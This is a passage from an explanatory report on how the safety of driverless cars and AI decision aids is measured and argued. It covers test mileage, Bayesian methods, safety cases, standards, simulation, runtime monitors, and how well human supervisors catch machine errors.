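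Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so testing can measure their rates sooner. But a lower crash rate doesn't guarantee a lower death rate, because a car could have fewer minor bumps than a human driver and still be worse at avoiding the rare collisions that kill.

All of these figures assume that the cars fail at a constant rate and that the human benchmark is known exactly. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that the benchmark is uncertain. The American death rate fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many crashes go unreported. The benchmark also depends on the choice of roads. With Rhode Island's 2025 rate of 0.47, the first figure in the table rises from 275 million miles to about 640 million. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion of the RAND study, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2025) adds that companies have an incentive to choose whichever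 baseline makes them look best.

The assumption of 100 cars is the easiest to challenge, since commercial robotaxi fleets already drive far more miles a year than RAND's hypothetical fleet. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads is hardly a test before deployment. If they were as dangerous as human drivers, about 96 people would die while the company collected the data.

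### Adding evidence from before the road test

The RAND calculation leaves out what engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. A Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities assigned to the possible failure rates before the test. The usual Bayesian method needs a complete prior, which few engineers could justify. They tend to pick a mathematically convenient one, and when the test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on that choice.

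Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to driverless cars. The assessor states an engineering goal, how confident they are that the car meets it, and the lowest failure rate any car could plausibly have. Many priors fit these statements, and the assessor must use the one that gives the least favourable result.

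In the main example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and the assessor is 90% confident before the test that the car meets it. If nobody dies in the test, the least favourable prior puts the other 10% on a car only just worse than a human driver, because that is the hardest kind of bad car to detect. The odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a death improves the odds very slightly, because a good car is slightly more likely than a bad one to drive a mile without killing anyone. Improving the odds by the required factor of 2.1 takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure.

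An assessor who is only 10% confident starts at odds of 1 to 9 and has to improve them by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. By the same formula, an assessor who starts at 50% confidence needs about 273 million miles, almost exactly what RAND calculated without a prior.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the necessary prior confidence on simulation, the record of similar systems that passed the same checks, and separate safety subsystems that stop the car. These subsystems need not use machine learning, so they can be simple enough to verify by conventional methods. The researchers concede that it is still unclear how to justify priors strong enough for driverless cars.

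This is a serious limitation, because the result in their example depends mostly on the prior. Being 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than a person is a stronger claim than the one the test is meant to support, which is only that the car is no worse than a person. An assessor who began at 95% would not need any road tests. A regulator given such an argument should probably spend more time questioning the 90% than checking the number of miles driven.

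A company that adopts this method because it requires fewer miles when there are no deaths must also accept a much higher requirement after one. With the 90% prior, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, by Zhao and colleagues' formula. The rule of three, adjusted for one failure, would require about 435 million. The method requires more because, after a death, the least favourable prior is one in which a good car is almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that this car is not a good one.

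### When the software changes

Everything so far assumes that the system doesn't change during the test. Driverless cars do change, and Koopman warns that every software update, perhaps every week, may invalidate the earlier experience.

A repair can make a program worse. Littlewood points out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that its effects can't be predicted from the failures before it. He thinks the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free running since the last fix. This would be hopeless for a fleet with weekly updates, because about 65,000 cars would have to drive day and night at 25 miles per hour to cover 275 million miles before the next update.

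Companies might prefer to rely on the trend in disengagements (when a human driver takes over), which Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) think is useful for planning tests but not for judging safety. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, they fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports. The best models estimated that the car had an even chance of driving another 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. If the latest update has made the car much worse, the estimate will not change until the failures begin. Disengagements can also become rarer without the car becoming safer, since a driver who has come to trust it may not take over when necessary.

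Starting again from zero after every update is too pessimistic if the change is small. In the 2020 paper's compromise, the assessor states how confident he is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If he is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and if he is 80% confident, about 170 million.

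The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor had a strong prior about the old version and has only a weaker, second-hand one about the new. If he can justify the same 90% confidence in the new version directly, he should use that instead. The calculation also applies to moving the same car to a new city, except that the assessor's confidence is then about the roads.

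It is hard to justify 99% confidence that retraining a neural network has made nothing important worse, because retraining may change millions of parameters at once and leaves no changed lines of code for a reviewer to read.

### When test conditions differ from use

A test measures the failure rate only for the mix of situations it contains. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in use must have exactly the same distribution as those in the test. They describe software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. The supplier's records contain no such cases because nobody thought them relevant, so a customer whose equipment occasionally produces that combination will see failures that are missing from the records.

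Their condition, taken literally, would rule out almost every test of a car, since no two weeks of traffic are identical. The lower the target failure rate, the more closely a test has to match real use. If one input in a million is of a kind missing from the test, and the software fails on every such input, the true failure rate is at least one in a million. That hardly affects a claim of one failure in 1,000 inputs, but it makes a claim of one in a billion wrong by a factor of at least 1,000, however long the test was.

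Hidden dependencies can also make test results misleading. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not rely on satellite navigation signals in any way. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Years of failure-free running with a good signal would not have revealed the dependence.

Trials may also not be independent. A thousand taxis in one city all go through the same power cut, so if only a power cut triggers a certain fault, the number of trials is the number of power cuts. A fleet could drive 275 million miles in a year with just one power cut. The rule of three is therefore least reliable for failures that a whole fleet shares.

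### Where measurement is practical

Ashmore (2014), who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, objects in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers sometimes give up on measurement too soon, and argues that even a rough figure is useful. For example, a machine might have a critical part that fails once in 100,000 uses, and software that performs a separate function, with a mechanical backup that fails once in 100 uses. If engineers assume that the software is practically perfect, they will try to improve the critical part. But if the software also fails once in 100 uses, independently of the backup, both will fail together once in 10,000 uses. That is ten times as often as the critical part fails, so the engineers would be working on the wrong problem.

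Some software is also quick to test. Showing with 99% confidence that software fails no more than once in a million uses takes about 4.6 million tests without a failure. Ashmore's automated equipment ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so one core could finish them in about four hours. He estimated that a 32-core computer could try every possible input to a small control program, about 134 million combinations, within a day.

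This is consistent with Butler and Finelli, who found that slow systems are an exception. About 16 months of testing could show that a program meets their target if it receives one input a day and can process each in a tenth of a second. Flight-control software, which receives ten or more inputs a second, would need over a million years of testing. Ashmore accepts that continuously running software is a problem, since his 4.6 million tests would become 4.6 million hours.

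Computers are now fast enough to simulate very long tests, but Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that the tester must then trust the simulated environment and the oracle, the method for deciding whether each answer is right. A second program can serve as the oracle for a control program with a precise specification, but no specification defines what counts as a pedestrian in a car's camera images. There are also far too many possible images to test them all.

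A diagnostic program falls in between. It handles one case at a time, and a hospital could run it on 30,000 old scans in an afternoon. If it made no mistakes, and the scans matched those of future patients, the hospital could claim an error rate below one in 10,000. But the hospital needs to know the right answer for every scan. If that answer comes from specialists who are wrong more than once in 10,000 cases, the hospital cannot tell the program's mistakes from theirs.

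## Safety cases, standards and other evidence besides mileage

When no practical test can settle whether a system is safe, engineers also draw evidence from how it is built. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, give the example of a skyscraper. Each design is unique and nondestructive tests reveal little, so engineers gain confidence that the building will stay up by calculating its stability under expected forces.

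In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that to justify a claim of less than one failure in a billion uses, engineers need a nearly complete understanding of how a system works and what could go wrong. They think nobody can have this understanding of learned software, so they would trust the learned parts as little as possible and guard them with simpler components. But a car cannot perceive its surroundings without learned software, so some trust in it is unavoidable, and assessors need evidence to support that trust.

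### How engineers build a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this lorry stops safely if it meets heavy snow". Evidence is test results, analyses and other established facts. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, often by dividing the claim into smaller ones. A careful safety case also includes and answers rebuttals, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

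In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) work through an example about automated lorries that drive between depots on motorways. Heavy snow is outside the lorry's operational design domain, so if a snowstorm begins mid-journey, the lorry has to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping. The main claim is that the lorry poses no unreasonable risk when it leaves its domain. The table shows the supporting claims, with evidence and rebuttals invented for illustration.

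| Claim | Evidence | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| The lorry measures snowfall and identifies the type of road correctly | Tests of the snow detector in real storms | The tests used dry snow, and wet snow sticks to the camera |
| It recognises when these conditions are outside its domain | Checks of the rule that compares them with the permitted conditions | The rule permits some snow in which the lorry cannot brake in time |
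| It then carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre | Trials on a test track | Snow hides the edge of the hard shoulder |

In the example, the engineers start from a general template that lacks the claim about the manoeuvre. A lorry that correctly detected a storm and then drove on through it could still satisfy that template. Loba and colleagues treat the omission as a sign that the template needs correcting.

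A safety claim can be much easier to test in parts. Suppose a lorry meets heavy snow once in 1,000 hours, fails to recognise it one time in 100, and fails to carry out a safe stop one time in 100, so that it fails to stop safely about once in 50,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 150,000 hours of driving without such a failure, nearly all of it without heavy snow. Engineers could instead take the lorry to a snowy region, test the detector in 300 storms, and try the stop 300 times on a track. But these results can be combined only if they apply to the same conditions. If the test region has dry snow and the customers' roads have wet snow, the one-in-100 figure for the detector may be badly wrong.

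Loba and colleagues want the operator to use safety performance indicators to keep checking the claims once the lorries are in service. One indicator might be the share of snowfalls that the detector misses. If the detector misses too many, the company might add a sensor or narrow the domain, then revise the argument to match.

Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases assume a fixed specification and a known list of ways to fail. Developers discover much of what a large AI model can do only after training it. A supplier may also update the model without notice, leaving a hospital with a safety case for a version it no longer uses.

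### What the standards require

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades them by four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only when needed, such as one that shuts down a reactor, level 1 means less than one dangerous failure in 10 demands. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 means less than one in 10,000. For a system that runs continuously, the limits go from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at level 1 to one in 100 million hours at level 4.

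For software, these levels are target failure rates, not measured ones. The draft of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that the probability of systematic failures, which include those from design faults, cannot in general be quantified. It still lets a manufacturer claim the target rate after meeting all the requirements, which are based on industry's experience and judgement. A level 4 rating is therefore good evidence that engineers used demanding methods, but not that anyone has observed the software fail less than once in 100 million hours.

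The draft sorts AI software into three classes. It covers class I, which existing methods can handle, and class II if the developer also meets the requirements of a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III, for which nobody has identified adequate methods. One part of that specification was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The second edition of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) is still in force. Voting on the third closed on November 13, 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely publication date.

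ISO 26262 applies a similar approach to electronics in road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means that drivers can hardly prevent the harm). *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) has a table of the resulting safety levels, which amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest. A fault that could kill (3), in a common driving situation (4), but that almost any driver could correct (1) totals 8, or level B. Without a driver, controllability becomes 3 and the same fault needs level D. Engineers may build a level D function from two level B parts, but only if the parts are sufficiently independent.

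A car can meet ISO 26262 and still drive badly, because the standard concerns malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers some other causes of bad driving, including incomplete specifications and components that perform too poorly, such as a camera that cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. It requires engineers to keep looking for such weaknesses once the car is on the road, but following it does not prove that they have found them all.

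The current edition of ISO 26262 is from 2018 (ISO), and ISO was balloting a draft of the next edition in October 2026. ISO 21448 is still in its first edition (ISO, 2022), and a revision is at the working-draft stage.

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision, requires a full safety case. The first edition (UL, 2020) included long lists of prompts to remind developers of topics they might overlook. The third and latest edition extended the standard to lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). UL 4600 does not set a maximum crash rate, so a developer can produce a complete and well-organised safety case for a car that a city still considers too dangerous.

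ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance on making the safety argument for AI components in road vehicles throughout the components' life cycle. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less international agreement than a full standard. A developer can follow it and still not know how often a neural network fails in conditions its data doesn't cover.

The main standards for medical devices are ISO 14971, on managing risk, and IEC 62304, on developing and maintaining software. IEC 62304 requires more care where a software failure could cause worse injuries. Neither standard sets a maximum error rate for diagnostic programs.

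### Scenario tests graded by difficulty

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for driverless cars similar to the one people pass to qualify to drive. The method, developed at the University of Michigan, lets an outside body test a car without access to its software.

The test covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. For each skill, the researchers use recordings of real traffic to define a range of situations and grade each by difficulty. A cut-in counts as high-risk if avoiding a collision takes harder braking than 99% of drivers used in the recorded cases. The researchers leave out trivial situations and those in which nobody could avoid a collision, and they sample the hard ones most densely. They run each case three times, and a car that collides in any run fails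 the skill.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving program, in a simulation of a university's test track. The program passed the tests for six of 14 driving skills. It collided in 79% of the cases where a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crosswalk, and in 71% of those where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. It also failed the left turn across oncoming traffic, although it collided in fewer than 3% of those cases. Even where it passed, it often drove too cautiously. It overreacted in about four in five cases where another vehicle cut in front of it, which on a real road could lead to it being hit from behind.

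The researchers also tested a real Tesla, running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software, on two of the skills, and it passed all ten cases. They meant this only to show that the method works with a physical car. Ten passes prove little about the Tesla, because a car that crashed in a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

The method uses 36 cut-ins to represent all cut-ins by assuming that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, though the researchers assume less similarity for harder cases. This assumption may not hold for learned software, because a small change in its input sometimes changes its output completely. Autoware had a fault that made it freeze in a small roundabout, but only when another vehicle was in one particular position relative to it. A fixed set of cases could easily miss this fault, which the researchers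 found only in a longer simulation. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) warns that developers may also end up tuning a car to pass tests of this kind. The 14 skills cover only crash types that made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county.

### Simulation weighted towards rare events

In the longer simulation, the car drives whole laps of the track among simulated human drivers. Dangerous moments are so rare in normal traffic that most of this driving would provide no useful evidence. Liu and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which makes rare events more common and then corrects the result for their increased frequency.

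Suppose another driver runs a red light at one junction in 100,000, and the car being tested fails to avoid a collision one time in five. The car then crashes at two junctions in a million. If a simulator makes drivers run the light at one junction in 100, the car will crash about 20 times in 10,000 junctions. Each crash is counted as a thousandth of a crash, because the simulator made its cause 1,000 times too common. The corrected total is 0.02 crashes in 10,000 junctions, or two in a million, as before. If drivers ran the light at the real rate, it would take about ten million junctions to see 20 crashes.

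After about 3,500 simulated laps, the researchers estimated that Autoware would crash once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They had bypassed its perception and given it the true position of every object, so perception errors caused none of the crashes. Some faults were easy to understand. For example, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction to yield to a car facing a red light, because it ignored traffic lights when predicting how other vehicles would move.

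The estimate depends on simulated people behaving as real people would around this particular car. Liu and colleagues adjusted their simulated drivers' mistakes until the crash rate was 2.93 per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that such a match is not enough, because a new driving program may occasionally do something strange that confuses other drivers. A simulator that is accurate for another program will miss the resulting crashes if it does not model this confusion.

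The weighting can also miss situations that are easy for people but hard for the software, because the simulator uses estimates of when a human driver would crash to select which manoeuvres to make more common. Those situations get no extra weight, so a few thousand laps may never include them.

When a simulator is inaccurate, a bad result is a stronger reason to refuse a car than a good result is to approve one. Even if the Michigan estimate is ten times too high, Autoware is still 100 times worse than a person. But with errors that large, nobody could use the simulator to tell whether a good car is slightly safer than a person or several times more dangerous.

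### Formal models of safe driving

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, wanted to prove that a car's decisions are safe rather than estimate how often they go wrong. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must also take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

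For the rule about hitting a car from behind, the minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

where v is the speed of the car behind, w is the speed of the car in front and ρ is the response time. The car behind may accelerate by at most a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b. The car in front is assumed never to brake harder than B. The formula adds the distance covered while responding to the distance needed to stop, and subtracts the distance in which the front car stops. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

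For two cars travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), a response time of half a second, and values of 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B, the safe distance is about 55 metres. The proof works by induction. If the rear car starts at a safe distance and responds correctly whenever the distance becomes unsafe, it cannot hit the car in front before it has either stopped or regained a safe distance.

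The guarantee fails if the car in front brakes harder than the model assumes. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance is 66 metres, and a car following 55 metres behind may hit it. Engineers could allow for any braking by treating the front car as stationary, but this would require a gap of 111 metres and disrupt normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values the model assumes.

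Even with good values, the model guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. The proof also holds only if the sensors give correct information. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose separate sensing systems that each detect every object, and think that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate them. The arithmetic is plausible if the systems fail independently. Two systems that each fail once in 32,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and showing each rate takes 96,000 hours without a failure. But the calculation does not hold if heavy rain makes both systems fail together.

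### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a complex component's decisions during operation and can veto them. Jackson and colleagues describe a common design, Simplex, in which a sophisticated controller runs alongside a simple one that engineers have checked thoroughly. Designers work out the conditions from which the simple controller can always recover, and that controller takes over when the system is about to leave them. The Boeing 777 has a secondary controller of this kind, based on the control laws of the older 747. ISO/IEC guidance (2024) also covers using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls.

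This design assumes that the monitor has reliable information about its surroundings. An aircraft's monitor can get speed and altitude from instruments, but a car's monitor has to detect whether anyone is in the road. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a car cannot be simple enough to verify, sensitive enough to prevent collisions, and tolerant enough not to brake without reason, all at the same time. For example, a monitor might use lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and brake when 10% of the beams bounce back from something close. It might then stop for a snowstorm but miss a motorcycle that blocks only 5% of the beams. An algorithm that filters out the snowflakes could make the monitor too complicated to verify.

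Their solution requires the main software to give the monitor a certificate before driving ahead. The certificate contains lidar readings that show a clear path, spaced closely enough that no obstacle above a certain size could fit between them. The main software can leave out readings from snowflakes, but it cannot make up readings, because the sensor signs each one electronically. Checking a certificate is much simpler than interpreting the whole scene. The researchers formally verified a lidar version and tried it on a race car. The method can still fail if the sensor or brakes fail, if the obstacle is too small, or if someone, such as a child, enters the path just after the readings are taken.

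### Testing outside the intended conditions

A monitor can also detect unfamiliar inputs, but Lohn argues that this is not enough, because detection does not show how badly the system will perform and a driverless car has nobody to hand over to. He recommends out-of-distribution testing, which measures performance on inputs unlike the training data. In his experiments, performance declined gradually as the inputs became less familiar, sometimes at a rate comparable to people's.

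For the automated lorry, this would mean driving it on a closed track in heavier snow than its domain allows. If its driving gets only slightly worse, a late warning from the snow detector may do little harm, but if the lorry leaves its lane almost immediately, the detector has to be nearly perfect. Engineers can only test the unfamiliar conditions they think of, however, and a lorry whose driving worsens gradually in snow may still fail suddenly in smoke.

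### When a safety case only confirms what its authors want

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants approval. Loba and colleagues find that carmakers often leave the argument until the end of development. The people writing it then tend to build it around the evidence they already have, and may not notice what is missing. Loba and colleagues link this bias to serious accidents, citing Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

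Carmakers have another reason to write one-sided safety cases. Loba and colleagues recommend safety cases partly as a defence against legal liability, and a company that expects to use its safety case in court may hesitate to record doubts in it.

Their main remedy is to develop the argument alongside the system from the start. A claim that lacks evidence can then lead to a new test or a different design while the system is still easy to change. This makes gaps easier to find, but it leaves the company judging its own work. The draft of IEC 61508 therefore sets minimum levels of independence for the people who check and assess a system. Outside tests like Michigan's also help, because the developer does not choose the results. It would make sense to also pay an independent team to write rebuttals, since a reviewer who only checks the claims on the page could easily miss one that was left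 out, like the claim about the lorry's manoeuvre.

Data from service can show that a safety argument was too optimistic, but this helps only if the company acts on it. Loba and colleagues accept that when an indicator crosses its threshold, it may sometimes be right to change the threshold. This is reasonable because early thresholds are partly guesswork, but it also gives a company an easy way to explain away a warning. An outside assessor should probably have to approve any such change.

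## The reliability of people and machines working together

People who argue that a system is safe often count a human supervisor as a second layer of protection, like the second flight computer in an aircraft. Suppose a diagnostic program gets 2% of cases wrong, and a doctor working alone also gets 2% wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only one case in 2,500. But some cases are difficult for both, as they are for separately written versions of the same program. The doctor also usually sees the program's answer before deciding, and can easily repeat its mistake.

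### The joint error rate

The rate at which machine errors get past a supervisor is

joint miss rate = machine's error rate × probability that the person misses the error, given that the machine made it

Testers can measure the last part only on cases that the machine gets wrong. A doctor's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor substitute.

In 10,000 cases, a machine with a 2% error rate makes 200 errors. A supervisor who catches 90% of them misses 20, so the joint miss rate is 0.2%. A supervisor who catches only 40% misses 120, which raises the joint rate to 1.2%. That is 30 times the 0.04% obtained by multiplying the machine's 2% error rate by a 2% miss rate for the supervisor.

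Supervisors also add errors by overriding correct outputs. The table uses an assumed override rate of 1% for the 9,800 cases that the machine gets right.

| Errors in 10,000 cases | No supervisor | Supervisor catches 90% | Supervisor catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that get through | 200 | 20 | 120 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 0 | 98 | 98 |
| Total | 200 (2%) | 118 (1.18%) | 218 (2.18%) |

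A supervisor who catches 40% of a machine's errors can still make the results worse by overriding correct decisions. If e is the machine's error rate, c the share of errors the supervisor catches and f the share of correct decisions the supervisor wrongly overrides, the total error rate is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f. The supervisor reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f. With a 2% machine error rate and a 40% catch rate, f has to be below about 0.8%. If the machine improves to one error in 1,000, f has to be below about 0.04%, so a more accurate machine needs a supervisor who wrongly overrides it much less often.

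A catch rate of 40% is plausible. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite a study of 16 Kenyan clinics whose staff used a language model. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of them ended up in the final notes, so the clinicians kept out only 42%. In 118 visits, an existing risk to the patient was fully removed. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious harm attributed to the software. The notes therefore show how often bad advice got past the clinicians, not how often it injured patients.

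### When people accept wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested automation bias in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants reviewed descriptions, X-rays and laboratory results of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They were right 73.0% of the time on two cases without AI. They then saw six cases with an AI prediction, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one.

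The standard predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased ones lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%. On these figures, AI advice would reduce a hospital's overall accuracy if more than about one prediction in five were biased. Such a bias is a common-cause failure, and the study suggests clinicians would not reliably stop it.

Regulators have proposed explanations as a remedy, so about half of the participants also saw an image-based explanation of each prediction. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 points without them, a difference that chance could easily produce.

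A small British experiment comes closer to measuring the catch rate the formula needs. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that ten breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A hospital that tested its readers without AI would expect them to miss 29% of those cancers, but with AI they would miss 61%. The readers may have taken the absence of a prompt to mean there was nothing to find.

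In another experiment Sánchez describes, some suggestions were wrong rather than missing. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms using what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Radiologists of every level graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. The results show that expertise only partly protects against wrong suggestions, but the figures can't be applied to routine screening, because real products make far fewer mistakes and nobody's health depended on the answers in the experiment.

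Training may not be enough either. In a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, errors planted in a language model's advice still made their reasoning less accurate. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

When researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert, it did similar damage, so doctors are not especially gullible about machines. This suggests that the order of work matters. A hospital could make its doctors' judgement more independent by having them record a diagnosis before they see the program's. That takes longer, and a doctor may still abandon a correct diagnosis afterwards, but the hospital would have a record of the change.

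### A trial in which AI support helped

AI support can also make people more reliable. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results of a Swedish trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, an AI program marked suspicious areas and scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

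| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The radiologists using AI found more cancers without more false alarms, and Sánchez reports that their reading workload fell by 44%.

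The improvement in sensitivity may not have led to better outcomes. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers occurred per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have come to light later, or perhaps never. Finding a cancer early may save a life, but it leads to needless treatment if the cancer would never have caused trouble. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. Its firmest result is that replacing most second readings with AI did not make screening worse. The researchers had decided in advance to count up to 20% more interval cancers as "no worse", and the upper end of their confidence interval was 18% more.

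Sánchez suggests that AI support works best when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in seconds, whereas checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This idea is plausible but untested, and it doesn't explain the British readers' results, since they had nothing to check when the AI missed a cancer.

### Attention, handover time and skill

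A radiologist examines an image and makes a decision every time, while the driver of a Level 2 car has to notice a failure that triggers no alert, possibly after months without one. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the NTSB, the US accident investigator, concludes from decades of research that people are poorly suited to this kind of monitoring.

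The report examines two crashes in 2024 in which Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary cars at over 70 mph. Neither driver braked. In San Antonio, where one person died, the Ford's driver looked at the road for a total of one second in the five seconds before the crash, in glances of 0.4 seconds or less. Each glance was enough to reset the timer of the camera system that warns inattentive drivers. In Philadelphia, where two people died, the driver was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone. Investigators found that the camera system classed a driver looking at a phone on top of the steering wheel as watching the road.

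Drivers also adapt to the warnings. Malay Mail (2024) reports that 14 people in a study drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and set off 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. They usually responded by nudging the wheel, and many soon learned the timing of the reminders, according to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from the American road safety institute IIHS. In a four-week trial of Volvo's system, 29 drivers were distracted 30% of the time. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports that two of the three groups in that trial became more distracted or drove hands-free more often in the last two weeks, while the third did so often from the start.

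The NTSB wants cars to add up repeated short glances away from the road, which might have produced a warning in San Antonio. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that already does this. In a Munich simulator, 22 people each made five 25-minute drives in a hands-free car that handled everything correctly until near the end of the last drive, when it failed to slow down for a construction barrier and gave no warning. Eight drivers came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two crashed.

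Two of the 22 drivers crashed, a catch rate of 91%, but with so few drivers the share who would crash could be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence. The drivers also knew it was their last session, and their glances away from the road had become shorter again, perhaps because they expected a surprise. A separate group of 23 drove a car that regularly reached its limits and prompted them to take over. They trusted it less and responded better when it failed without warning. Occasional visible failures may therefore keep a driver attentive, although the researchers ran the two groups months apart and did not assign people to them at random.

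This creates a problem for carmakers, because experiencing failures keeps drivers alert, and a better car fails less often. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year will see a failure about once a month if the car fails every 1,000 miles, but only once in 83 years if it fails every million. The NTSB cites research in which drivers were considerably more distracted with newer systems that steered for longer without interruption than with older ones from the same manufacturer. It also mentions a design that may help, in which the driver and the car share the steering. The car keeps to the centre of the lane less precisely, but the driver stays more involved.

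A Level 3 car warns the driver when they need to take over, so the driver's response time becomes the main limit on reliability. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. One analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels 85 metres in 2.72 seconds.

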